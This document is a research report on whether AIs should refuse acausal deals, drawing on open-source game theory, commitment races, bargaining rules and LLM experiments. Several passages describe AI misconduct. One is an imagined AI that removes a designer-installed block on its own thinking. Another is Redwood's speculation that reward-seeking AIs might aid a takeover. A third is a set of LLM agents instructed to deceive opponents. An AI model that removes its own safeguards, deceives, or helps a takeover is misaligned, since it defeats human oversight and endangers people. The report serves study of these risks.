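Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of their setup. An acausal proposal involves no exchange. If an AI did receive another party's code and could prove that the party would keep its side of the deal, the proposal would be verifiable, and blanket refusal would allow the AI to accept it. The argument from open-source games therefore conflicts with blanket refusal only if an AI can learn another party's policy without receiving that party's code.

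Duclaux and colleagues have a relevant result, although they aren't writing about acausal trade. They say that a player has undetectable deviations if it could always switch to a program that makes whatever move the player likes, without changing anything its opponent observes. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a player defects in every equilibrium where the players don't randomise between programs. Its opponent then does best to defect too, so one such player is enough to prevent cooperation.

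In the sparing offer, the simulators can inspect the AI, but the AI cannot inspect them. If they prefer to keep their ten planets, they could replace a program that hands over the planets with one that doesn't, and the AI would not notice. By this result, the AI should expect no planets and spare nobody. This conclusion would not follow if the simulators valued keeping promises for its own sake, because the game would then no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

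A supporter of logical decision theory would also deny that the deviation is undetectable. A superintelligence might work out how civilisations like ours tend to behave, including whether they tend to cheat. A simulator that decides to cheat would then have to expect that others reasoning in the same way will also cheat, and that AIs will predict it. This is the best reply available, but it requires an AI to deduce the habits of civilisations it has never observed. The theorems about FairBot give no reason to think an AI could do this, because they assume that each side can read the other's code.

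Most real cases probably fall between full knowledge and none. Duclaux and colleagues modeled this range by giving each program only a probability for each possible opponent. A program cooperated if the total probability of opponents it would cooperate with under full information was high enough. They called this threshold the program's caution. They then varied transparency, the fraction of a program's uncertainty about its opponent that the available evidence removed.

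Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. In one version, the evidence concerned how the opponent behaved, and programs required 80% confidence. Every equilibrium was mutual defection at 47% transparency, but at 48% full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. The threshold was 14% transparency for programs that required 50% confidence, and 100% for those that required certainty. Below the threshold, populations settled on mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they kept cycling.

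An AI that could lose everything to a hostile proposal has reason to demand near certainty before accepting one. On this model, refusal does as well as anything else for such an agent unless it can read its opponents' policies almost completely.

In Soares's example, humans reading an AI's mind miss a hidden password that an alien superintelligence finds. The AI and the alien can make an open-source deal if each can read the other. The humans cannot rely on such a deal with the AI, however good their intentions, because the AI can change its conduct without their noticing.

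Watching how an AI behaves is a poor substitute for reading its policy. Duclaux and colleagues note that a program whose responses an observer has seen only on certain tests could behave differently everywhere else. Tests deter cheating only if the program cannot tell them from real situations, a condition Matolcsi designed his simulations to meet.

### Language models as readers and writers of programs

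Until recently, the only players in these games were hand-written programs. Language models can now write and read these programs, though their reading lacks the certainty of a proof. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested both abilities in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*.

The reading test used 239 programs that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. A model was given one program's code and had to predict whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The researchers ran each program to get the correct answer. They also tested the models on code with the comments and class names removed, and on code with every name replaced by a meaningless string.

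| Model | Original code | Comments and class names removed | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The best models were clearly following the logic of the code, since removing the names made little difference to their scores. They did worse on programs that acted partly at random. These models were from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

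An accuracy of 88% might be good enough for a prisoner's dilemma but not for deals with more at stake. Suppose a model misjudges honest and dishonest opponents equally often, 12% of the time, and that honest opponents read it correctly. With the payoffs in the first table, recognising an honest opponent gains 1 over refusing, and trusting a dishonest one loses 1. Reading is then better than refusing everyone if more than 12% of opponents are honest. If trusting a dishonest opponent loses 100 instead, more than 93% have to be honest. The benchmark may also overstate the models' accuracy, because its programs came from a library for research on the game and not from opponents trying to fool a reader. The models also only had to work out how a program treats an unconditional cooperator, which is easier than working out how it will treat the model reading it.

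In the second experiment, copies of the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Some were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped, including in how they presented their code. Each pair played ten matches, and between matches each copy could revise its program after seeing the opponent's previous code. The researchers ran this ten times for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and ten times for the Coin Game, in which players on a grid collect coins and hurt each other by taking coins of the other player's colour.

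The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often but did not do much better than them. All three types tended to score highest against the cooperative agents, which lost somewhat to the other two. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which types would spread if higher payoffs meant more copies. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones.

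The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. The agents relied more and more on what had happened in earlier matches, which is ordinary reciprocity. An AI considering an acausal proposal has no earlier matches to learn from, so these results are better evidence about repeated dealings than about acausal trade.

Without such mechanisms, recent models behave much more like DefectBot. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models consistently defected in one-off social dilemmas, whether or not they reasoned before answering. In another approach, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) has language models approximately interpret each other's policy code, which replaces FairBot's proofs with informed guesses.

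Models seem to respond to signs that another agent's decisions will match their own. In controlled experiments for *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, they cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy of themselves. Identical instructions to be "rational" pushed different families of models in opposite directions. The researchers could predict a model's behavior in new situations from five to ten examples, but their method explained only about half of the variation on average, and 70% at best.

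*Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) looks at agents that influence each other without communicating or otherwise causally affecting each other. A comment on a related experiment, apparently also by Chan, distinguishes being willing to cooperate with similar reasoners from being able to identify them. A model that assumes other models will reason as it does may cooperate and be exploited, and the comment cites some evidence that GPT-5 was vulnerable to this. Such a model behaves like CooperateBot towards any opponent it mistakes for a partner, and it would have done better to refuse those opponents.

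## Should the refusal be fixed in advance, and would it last?

A threatener leaves an AI alone only if it expects the AI to keep refusing. An AI that decides case by case might give in to a severe enough threat, so it has a reason to fix its policy early and make it hard to undo. But then it cannot change the policy after learning more.

### Why agents might race to commit

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions. Such an agent does not care how its options arose, even if someone created them by making a threat. It will threaten others if it expects them to yield without retaliating. It will also yield to a credible threat, unless it expects yielding to invite many more.

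The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws away his steering wheel can no longer swerve, so an opponent who sees this and cares only about consequences will swerve. Both drivers therefore want to throw out the wheel first, and if they do it at the same time, they crash.

For distant agents, being first means settling your own policy before working out what the other agent has committed to, and has little to do with who acts earlier in time. In acausal bargaining, each side may be modeling the other's thoughts, so Kokotajlo thinks that bluffing is impossible and that both sides feel constant pressure to commit before thinking for long. He expects them to commit much sooner than is wise.

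Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AIs might do worse. An AI can bind itself by altering its code, and others may find its commitments easier to believe. Some AIs would be hard to retaliate against, and concern for reputation might restrain them less. He also says that when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and that he is now glad he had no way to make himself stick to it.

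### Two standards of fairness

In Kokotajlo's example of a disaster, two AIs only mean to defend themselves. Each thinks about game theory for a while, then rewrites itself to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One treats demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other treats demanding more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as bullying. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

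These solutions are rival definitions of a fair division. Nash's maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution wastes nothing and gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. They can differ when the parties value resources differently. For example, if one AI values resources linearly and the other values a share at its square root, giving the first a share x produces gains of x and √(1 − x). Nash's solution gives the first AI 2/3 of the resources, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it about 0.618.

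If the first AI uses Nash's standard, it claims 66.7% of the resources, and if the second uses the other standard, it claims 38.2%. These claims add up to 104.9%, so the two AIs go to war over the extra 4.9%.

### Refusal as an early commitment

Each of these AIs has committed itself both to resist and to punish, but blanket refusal requires only resistance. Two AIs that ignore every distant proposal cannot fight a war over their ideas of fairness, because neither punishes the other for asking too much. An AI also needs no theory of bargaining to adopt the policy, so a young AI is less likely to get the details wrong. Kokotajlo does not draw this conclusion from his example, but it is a point in favour of refusal.

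Refusal gives no protection against parties that have already committed to punishing it. In a later exchange, Kokotajlo said that threats cannot exploit an agent that never gives in, because exploitation must benefit the exploiter. Such an agent can still suffer if others carry out their threats, even though they lose by doing so. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who studies bargaining between AIs, replied that even an intelligent agent might commit to punishing refusal because it expects most others to yield, and then meet one that doesn't.

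Refusal can also harm others. An AI that ignores the sparing offer may kill the humans on its planet, and a distant party that cares about them could see this as a reason to punish it.

An AI that fixes its refusal early gives up deals before it knows how many honest partners exist, how much they could offer, or how well a mature mind could predict them. The estimates considered earlier put the loss anywhere from a few planets to a large share of everything the AI might achieve. An AI that commits on its first day is betting that the true loss is near the bottom of that range.

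The rule could stop applying once a more capable version of the AI learns to verify a distant party's policy. But the AI would then lose the rule's protection against any threat it had learned to verify. To stay protected, it would have to refuse those threats too, and it would then need some reason to refuse verified offers as well.

### Why updatelessness does not end the race

An updateless agent might seem to have no reason to race to commit first. In a game of Chicken, learning that its opponent has thrown away the steering wheel does not force it to swerve, and others have less reason to bully it if they know it is willing to crash into bullies.

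Kokotajlo points out that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. Martín Soto argues that these commitments are only as good as the agent's prior, meaning the beliefs it starts with. The prior can include the belief that the world is complicated and that the agent is probably missing something. But a prior can only cover so much, and Soto thinks it falls far short of what the agent would need to know to commit to anything forever. Other agents make the problem much harder, because the agent also needs beliefs about how they reason.

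An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Two updateless agents must divide a resource, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than 100%. Each thinks there is a 90% chance that the other will accept whatever is left and a 10% chance that it will insist on half. Demanding half guarantees 50%, but demanding 60% gets 54% on average, so both demand 60% and get nothing. Evidence that the other agent is stubborn would not help, because neither agent acts on it.

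DiGiovanni suspects that some agents would deliberately avoid updating, because an agent that compromises when it learns of others' demands loses bargaining power. He also doubts that a logical decision theory would lead all parties to the same fair demand. That would require their decision procedures to be so closely linked that one party's greed implied the other's, and he sees no reason to expect such a link. An agent hoping to get others to settle for less may just as well commit to making a high demand as to refusing one.

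An updateless AI keeps whatever policy its starting beliefs favor, even if those beliefs are wrong. It will permanently refuse every acausal proposal if it starts out expecting extortionists, but will keep accepting offers if it starts out expecting honest traders.

Kokotajlo has become fairly optimistic, though he still treats the problem as one of his main priorities. Agents are tempted to bully when they expect others to give in. If many agents have defences against exploitation, bullying wastes resources and might make the others gang up on the bully.

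### A solution its author came to doubt

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from 12 April 2025, argues that agents don't need to hurry. They can think as long as they like, provided they settle their commitments before they simulate the other side closely enough to see its commitments, and before they become too complex for the other side to read. Both sides would know this and choose demands likely to be compatible.

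The post adds a rule to limit the damage when demands overlap. Suppose two agents are dividing a pie. Each destroys anything the other takes beyond the share it was willing to leave, plus 0.5% of the pie for every 1% by which its own final share falls short of its demand. If both demand 51%, the demands overlap by 2%, and each agent ends up with 47%, so 6% of the pie is lost.

The total loss under this rule is three times the overlap, as long as both sides have something left. For the two AIs with different standards of fairness, an overlap of 4.9% would destroy about 14.6% of the resources. They would keep roughly 56.9% and 28.5%, which is a wasteful outcome but much better than all-out war.

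A day later, the author lowered the estimated chance of success to 75%, because two agents deciding what to commit to might accidentally imagine each other accurately enough for one to threaten the other. On 16 April, the author reported a "potentially fatal flaw". An agent could make an exception for opponents that had made themselves immovable before they knew about the exception. Yielding to these opponents avoids a fight without giving anyone a reason to become immovable, because the exception excludes anyone it influenced.

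But if sensible agents adopt this exception, those who commit early and in ignorance do best, and the race to commit first may resume. The author still thought the rule for overlapping demands might stop small disagreements from becoming disasters.

A commenter argued that refusing an immovable agent punishes its earlier decision to become immovable. If most such agents turn out to have made themselves that way, others will learn to suspect all of them. This argument resembles Soares's reply about agents that blind themselves, and it depends on the same unknown ratio of deliberate to natural punishers. An AI with a policy of blanket refusal would also be tempted to make an exception for immovable agents, because giving in to them seems to avoid harm without encouraging threats. If the AI can still revise its policy, it has to resist the case for an exception every time it meets an opponent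 that seems to qualify.

### An offer with a deadline

An AI that is unsure might refuse for now and reconsider when it is wiser. A commenter suggested to Kokotajlo that the first rule of acausal trade should be to build an enormous mind and think very carefully before simulating anyone. Kokotajlo found this plausible but doubted that every AI would follow it. He has since made a similar suggestion, that an AI should avoid thinking in detail about hostile agents until it has studied bargaining.

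An AI that waits in this way misses the deadline for accepting the sparing offer. Matolcsi ties this deadline to the AI's abilities rather than to a date. The AI may take as long as it needs to work out how to change its own goals reliably, but it breaks the terms if it builds successors that might detect the simulation, begins colonising space on a large scale, or runs computations because it expects them to strain the simulators' resources.

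The AI gains nothing by waiting until it is wiser to decide, because the result is the same as refusing outright. If it is in a simulation, the simulators stop it once it starts building smarter successors, so it never gets to reconsider. If its world is real, it becomes wiser, learns that nobody will reward it, and keeps the planet.

A mature updateless AI might still spare humanity after learning that its world was real, because that is the policy it would have wanted to follow before it knew. This could satisfy a distant partner who predicts what the mature AI will do, but not Matolcsi's simulators, who stop the AI before it matures. They could remove that deadline by rewarding an AI for how they predict it will act later, but they would then have to predict a much more capable mind than the one they were testing.

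Some proposed deals between people have a similar deadline. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some mutually beneficial deals are possible only while the parties are uncertain about the future. For example, two groups that each have an even chance of ending up with nearly everything may both prefer to agree on a split, but once one group knows it has won, it has little reason to share. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* says such deals must happen "early, or never", but warns that people could agree to hugely consequential terms before they are wise enough to. A young AI considering the sparing offer would face the same risk.

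### What the payers can promise

The civilisation making the offer has no such deadline. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research advised Matolcsi not to commit to the scheme. He said acausal trade could be very dangerous, so people should avoid unnecessarily strong commitments. He thought they should commit only to considering the argument carefully after superintelligence arrives, and to going ahead if it still seems good. This is sensible advice for the civilisation, but the AI would then have to bind itself to a deal that the civilisation may later reject.

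Wei Dai, who first proposed an updateless decision theory, doubted that people could commit to the scheme even if they wanted to. He compared Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, which the child would ignore as an adult.

Matolcsi replied that an adult would probably honour a solemn childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on action figures. He wanted to make a promise because he distrusted his future self. If he and his friends survived, a million years later he might no longer want to spend ten planets on rescuing strangers. If he had promised only to think carefully, he might decide he was a total utilitarian after all. He suggested promising to go ahead with the rescue if the costs and benefits still looked about as they had in 2024 and no serious new downsides had appeared.

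Another commenter thought an AI would think people were 50% likely to keep their word and would still accept. On the original terms, accepting could make sense. If responsiveness would be 50% with a reliable promise, a 50% chance that the promise fails reduces it to 25%, and the AI's expected gain falls from four planets to 1.5. But being unsure whether people will keep a promise doesn't justify an estimate of 50%. If the AI thinks they are less than 20% likely to keep it, responsiveness falls below 10% and the AI should refuse.

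Another participant asked Dai why he expected his future self to follow an updateless theory if promises could not bind that self. Dai said he no longer fully endorsed the theory. He added that if his future self did follow it, he would do so because he still thought it right, not because of an earlier commitment.

They also discussed the more general puzzle of why anyone would want to bind a later self who knows more. In the standard example, a traveller is stranded in the desert, and a driver who can predict his behavior will rescue him only if the traveller will pay on reaching town. Before the rescue, the traveller wants to be someone who will pay. Once he is at a cash machine, he would rather keep the money, even though he has learned nothing that makes his earlier reasoning wrong.

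An AI that has decided to refuse threats faces the same conflict when it meets a credible one. It may be able to resolve the conflict by changing its own code, but people have no comparable way to bind their distant successors. A lasting refusal by an AI is therefore easier to imagine than a lasting promise by humanity.

### An AI that cannot think about distant minds

Designers could also try to build in protection before an AI makes its own commitments. Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal on Arbital goes further than refusal and would stop an early AI from thinking about distant superintelligences at all.

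Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was not worried by the danger that Yudkowsky described. One of his objections was that AI researchers would dismiss such a concern as crazy, which would damage people's credibility when they raised better-founded concerns that also sounded strange. He thought people should raise it only if they had much stronger support for it.

Yudkowsky agreed that this would not be high on his list of things to explain to sceptics. He worried about an AI with enough computing power to be extremely dangerous but whose goals lead it to use only a fraction of that power. If it models a hostile mind with no such limits, that mind might be dangerous despite being smaller than the AI containing it. Christiano's tactical objection does not address this explanation of how the danger could arise, but neither the explanation nor the objection shows how likely the danger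 is.

*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* takes the danger seriously but argues that the proposed block would not last. Its example is a superintelligence built for one limited task, such as making two strawberries identical down to their cells. While still developing, the AI reads Vernor Vinge's *True Names*, in which hackers hunt a bandit whose delayed messages suggest he may not be on Earth. The AI begins to wonder whether the people instructing it are who they seem to be.

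The AI then notices that its thinking fails strangely whenever it tries to consider distant superintelligences. It sees that its makers probably installed the block to protect it, but that distant superintelligences posing as its makers might have installed it instead. The AI feels obliged to rule this out, so it removes the block. The essay's author would rather designers made sure that the AI's own defences against distant manipulation are aligned with human interests, but admits to having no idea how to do this.

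The story has a serious weakness, because to suspect that distant superintelligences installed the block, the AI has to think about them, which the block is meant to prevent. The block must therefore have partly failed before the AI decides to remove it. The AI must also be able to alter this part of its own mind, and must treat a remote suspicion as sufficient reason to do so. By the same reasoning, it could remove almost any safeguard, since a hostile party might have installed that too.

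The author acknowledges that this is only one imagined case and that generalising from it is open to obvious objections. The story still illustrates a practical difficulty, which is that designers would have to block every route to the forbidden subject, even fiction, without leaving a noticeable gap in the AI's reasoning. It makes it plausible that such a block could fail, but it doesn't show that most capable AIs would remove one.

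Blanket refusal avoids this problem because it lets the AI think about distant minds. The AI can understand why its makers chose the policy and examine the arguments for it. But it may also find that the policy makes it pass up good deals, which would give it a reason to stop refusing offers if it can rewrite itself. It would still have a reason to refuse threats if doing so deters anyone. It might therefore keep refusing only threats, unless it distrusts its ability to tell threats from offers.

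### What trained models do

No experiment has shown whether a superintelligence would keep a policy of refusal fixed in advance, but researchers have tested how language models reason about related problems. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues released a set of questions about problems like Newcomb's and found that more capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory, on which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what others will do. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that Anthropic found the same trend in its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7.

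This trend is only a rough guide to a model's views. According to a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, an essay about that model's evaluation, some of the questions are probably misleading. In one, an assistant notices that a training program will make another AI behave more like a causal decision theorist, and the model is asked whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times, which counts as the causal answer, but a model could think the warning unnecessary without accepting causal decision theory. Similarly, a preference for taking one box in Newcomb's problem does not show whether a model follows evidential or logical decision theory, because both recommend it.

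Kundu and colleagues tested behavior more directly by having nine models play a one-off prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar its opponent was to it, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and collected ten decisions from each model at each level. When they did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

Six models cooperated more as the stated similarity rose. They always defected at 0% and started always cooperating somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%, and tended to treat its opponent as a separate decision-maker whose choice it could not affect. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but stopped cooperating above that level. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly at every similarity level.

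The models mostly explained their cooperation as a way to get more for themselves, and seldom mentioned the total benefit to both players. Kundu and colleagues describe this reasoning with a simple mathematical model in which similarity, b, is the chance that an opponent will change its choice in the same way as the agent. With the payoffs used earlier in this report, an agent that switches from defection to cooperation expects 2b instead of 1, so it should cooperate when b is above 50%.

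This is close to the reasoning behind acausal trade, but some models cooperated on very little evidence. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 even responded to scores that were random noise. When models read each other's reasoning to judge similarity, they consistently rated each other as highly similar.

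A party that wanted to exploit these models could start by claiming to think like them. By default, the models neither refuse every proposal nor screen proposals carefully. But the researchers gave them the similarity scores, whereas an agent considering an acausal proposal has to infer the other party's existence and policy. The experiments also did not test whether the models would resist distant threats, or whether training could make such resistance last.

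Dai has raised a related concern about AIs that learn from people or defer to them. People often give in to threats, even empty ones, as do the heroes of many popular films. An AI that copied these habits would be unlikely to refuse every proposal. Kokotajlo replied that society still works despite this weakness, and that AIs that learn from people could become better than people at resisting threats. Dai thought exploitation could do much more harm in the future, because an exploiter could demand that its victims build an AI that served it and let that AI take over.

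Models might also respond to distant parties without accepting any theory of acausal trade. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026, speculates that some AIs motivated by reward or something similar might help with an AI takeover because they expect future AIs to reward them for it. It also mentions the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's suggestion that an AI concerned only with short-term reward might believe it was in a simulation. Such an AI would have a causal reason to please the simulators, so training it to reject acausal reasoning would not remove that reason.

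## Which policies lie between refusing everything and weighing every offer?

An AI can take a middle course between refusing every acausal proposal and judging each one on its merits. Conditional cooperators such as PrudentBot already do this, but they have to read the other party's code. Five other policies require different knowledge, such as what a fair division would be or how much harm a mistake could do.

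### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. A responder that considers an even split fair could reject every offer below $5. A proposer who knows this does best by offering $5. But if a proposer offers $4 anyway, both players get nothing, even though the offer was only $1 below an even split.

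Eliezer Yudkowsky's solution is to accept unfair offers just rarely enough that making them doesn't pay. If the offer is x dollars and the responder accepts with probability p, the proposer expects p × (10 − x). A fair offer would have given the proposer $5, so the unfair one is unprofitable when

p < 5/(10 − x).

An offer of $4 leaves the proposer $6, so the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6. An offer of $1 leaves the proposer $9, so the probability is just under 5/9.

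| Offer | Proposer keeps | Responder accepts just under | Responder's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | 83% | $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | 71% | $2.14 |
| $2 | $8 | 63% | $1.25 |
| $1 | $9 | 56% | $0.56 |

A responder that flatly refuses unfair offers gets nothing in any of these cases. Both rules discourage unfair offers, because the proposer never averages more than $5 under either. But when someone does make an unfair offer, the probabilistic rule wastes much less money. This matters most when the two sides honestly disagree about what is fair. If the proposer thinks $4 is fair, the deal fails about one time in six instead of every time.

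*Probabilistic Negotiation* objects that a rational proposer won't offer more under this rule than it would to a responder with a fixed threshold, and that an overconfident one may be tempted to offer less and hope to get lucky. Both points are correct. The rule has an advantage only when proposers make unfair offers despite it, and it may slightly increase the number who do.

*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* applies the same rule to threats. In its version of Chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, the one who swerves gets −1, and a crash is worth −100 to each. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves is worth 2 to each driver. If one driver commits to going straight and the other swerves with probability p, the committed driver expects 5p − 100(1 − p), which is less than 2 when p is below about 97%. By swerving 97% of the time, the second driver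 loses about 4 on average, instead of the 100 lost by never swerving, and the first driver still does worse than with the coin toss.

How often a target can safely give in depends on how much the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat, compared with what it hopes to gain. Say Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and threatens to destroy his $10,000, which would cost her $500. Bob can pay her just under a third of the time without making her threat profitable. If she threatens him anyway, he loses about $7,000 on average, instead of the $10,000 he would lose by always refusing. But Arbital's distant simulator risks so little compared with what it hopes to gain that the AI would have to refuse almost every time. If the threatener would enjoy carrying out the threat, making it is profitable however rarely the target gives in.

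The rule also requires the responder to know what the proposer would gain. A proposer who secretly has $20 to divide can claim to have $10, offer $5 and keep $15, and the responder will accept every time. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* advises refusing a threat when the target knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs. An AI facing a distant mind is usually in that position.

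Decision theory doesn't supply the fair split either. Arbital's page on the *ultimatum game* describes an updateless responder facing a causal proposer who can simulate it. The responder refuses anything below $9, so the proposer offers $9. The case of two logical agents is less straightforward, according to the page. *Cooperative Oracles*, which formalizes an earlier version of Yudkowsky's idea, simply assigns each player a set of outcomes that the player considers fair. An AI that revised its set whenever others rejected its terms would encourage more rejections, but one that never revised its set could keep losing deals over an honest disagreement.

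To apply the rule to the sparing offer, the AI has to guess how much the payers gain. Suppose they value the rescued planet as much as twenty of their own planets. If they pay ten planets for it, they gain the equivalent of ten, and the AI gains nine because it gives up one. An even split would give each side 9.5, so the AI accepts with a probability just under 95%. The rule protects an AI from unfair terms but not from promises that nobody will keep, because the calculation assumes that the simulators exist and will pay.

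### A limit on total losses

To guard against false promises, an AI could cap the total it will ever give up for proposals it cannot verify. No one seems to have published an analysis of such a cap for acausal proposals, so this argument is a reconstruction. The AI can apply the cap without knowing whether a distant party is honest, because it needs to know only the most it could lose by accepting, which is mainly a question about its own resources.

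Limiting how much the AI can lose to any one proposal guards against a ruinous mistake. In the screening model, an AI that could lose the whole reachable universe to one hostile proposal would need almost perfect accuracy. If it can lose at most ten planets, and one proposal in ten is good, it can tolerate accepting about one hostile proposal in fifteen. Arbital's paperclip maximiser demands everything, which exceeds any reasonable limit, so the AI can refuse it without working out whether its threat is real.

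With a limit of one billionth of its future resources, the AI might be able to accept the sparing offer, since Greenblatt thinks keeping humans alive would take well under that. It could not accept if a year's delay would lose it one part in a hundred million of those resources, Matolcsi's upper estimate. The choice of limit therefore partly determines in advance which honest offers the AI can accept.

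The limit has to apply to the total, because an AI that limited only what it gave up per proposal could still lose everything in small amounts. But a total limit can be used up. Suppose an AI will give up at most 100 planets, each hostile proposal asks for one, and the AI wrongly accepts one in a thousand. About 100,000 hostile proposals would use up the limit. At worst, the AI would then have 100 fewer planets and have to refuse every later proposal, including those from honest civilisations.

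A proposal reaches the AI when the AI thinks of it, so the order in which it considers possible minds determines who gets the planets. A million copies of the AI, each with its own limit of 100 planets, could also lose 100 million planets between them.

A limit makes deception less attractive, because a hostile party that might have tried for a whole universe can now gain at most 100 planets. It probably doesn't remove the incentive, since many simulators could still expect to gain more resources than they would use to prepare a proposal.

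If the AI will concede anything up to its limit when openly threatened, threateners have a reason to demand exactly that much. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) point out a related difficulty in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, which is that the right fixed sum to pay somebody to leave one in peace depends on how that party would otherwise have behaved. An AI can hardly estimate this for a distant mind. A limit therefore works better if the AI applies it only to offers and refuses threats outright.

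The sparing offer seems to be the case that a limit suits best, but the limit's biggest weakness there is that some losses are hard to measure in planets. The offer requires the AI to rewrite its own code permanently, and a mistake in the rewrite could change much more than how the AI treats humans. If the AI cannot put an upper bound on that damage, it cannot tell whether the offer fits within the limit, so it should refuse.

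### Time to withdraw

An AI could also agree provisionally and leave itself time to withdraw. The Boomerang protocol lets agents do this when they would otherwise race to commit. Each agent publishes its commitment on a shared record, and the commitment becomes binding only after a fixed period. Before the period ends, the agent files a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, which gives the agent a reason to keep the decision secret. A decision may depend on what happens to an earlier commitment, but normally not on what happens to a later one.

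Suppose two drivers in Chicken throw out their steering wheels a second apart, before either can see what the other has done. Normally they would crash, but under the Boomerang protocol the second driver can file a decision to withdraw its commitment unless the first driver withdraws. The first driver keeps its commitment, so the second swerves. Another rule lets the first driver wait for a better proposal, such as both stopping while the second pays a small amount. In the protocol's example, this raises the first driver's payoff from 10 to 11 and the second's from −20 to −1.

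The protocol needs a record that everyone trusts to show who committed first. Committing outside the protocol must also be harder than committing within it, or agents will avoid the waiting period. Distant minds share no such record, and no clock could establish which committed first. An AI could still delay its own commitments, but it could not make the other side do the same.

Others can take advantage of an AI that is willing to back down. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026), DiGiovanni considers an AI that demands 60% of a resource but will back down if it finds that the other side has made an incompatible commitment. If others can see that it will back down, they have a reason to demand more. DiGiovanni wrote the agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent catastrophic conflict between AIs. The center also warns that trying to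 prevent hasty commitments could delay useful ones too long.

Delay helps more against deception, provided the AI gets better at spotting tricks while it waits. In the first case of the screening table, an AI that wrongly accepts 1% of hostile proposals loses an average of 0.28 planets per proposal. If waiting lets it catch half of those mistakes before they become binding, it gains an average of 0.17 planets per proposal. This assumes that honest offers stay open in the meantime.

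The sparing offer allows some delay before its deadline. The AI could use that time to look for flaws in the proposal, but not to test whether its world is real.

### Making conflict less harmful

Some policies leave an agent's response to threats unchanged but reduce the damage if the two sides fail to agree. One example is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would have bargained without it. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs go to war because they have different standards of fairness. With such a change, they could keep those standards and still avoid the worst of the war.

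*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries that both want a desert with large oil reserves. Each country leaves the decision to a representative, who can demand the desert or yield it. If both representatives demand it with armies, the countries go to war and each gets −3. If only one demands it, that representative's country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both yield, each country gets 1.

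The countries can tell their representatives to leave the armies at home, send only a leader to make any demand, and treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were a war worth −3. The representatives then face the same choice as before, so they should demand the desert just as often. But if both demand it, there is no war, and each country actually gets 1.

Suppose each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, which is the game's symmetric equilibrium. Under the old instructions, one dispute in sixteen ends in war and each country's average payoff is 0.75. The new instructions raise that average to 1. Neither country does worse under the new instructions, however often the representatives make demands, so the countries don't need to know how often that will be. They only need to believe that the representatives will play two games with the same structure in the same way,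 and will never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does.

Each country's instruction must apply only if the other gives the same one. Otherwise a country could keep its army and invade, gaining 5 while its unarmed neighbour lost 5. An acausal version has the same difficulty as other conditional deals, because each side has to know the other's instructions. Strict refusal would rule out such an arrangement if the AI could not verify the other side's part in it.

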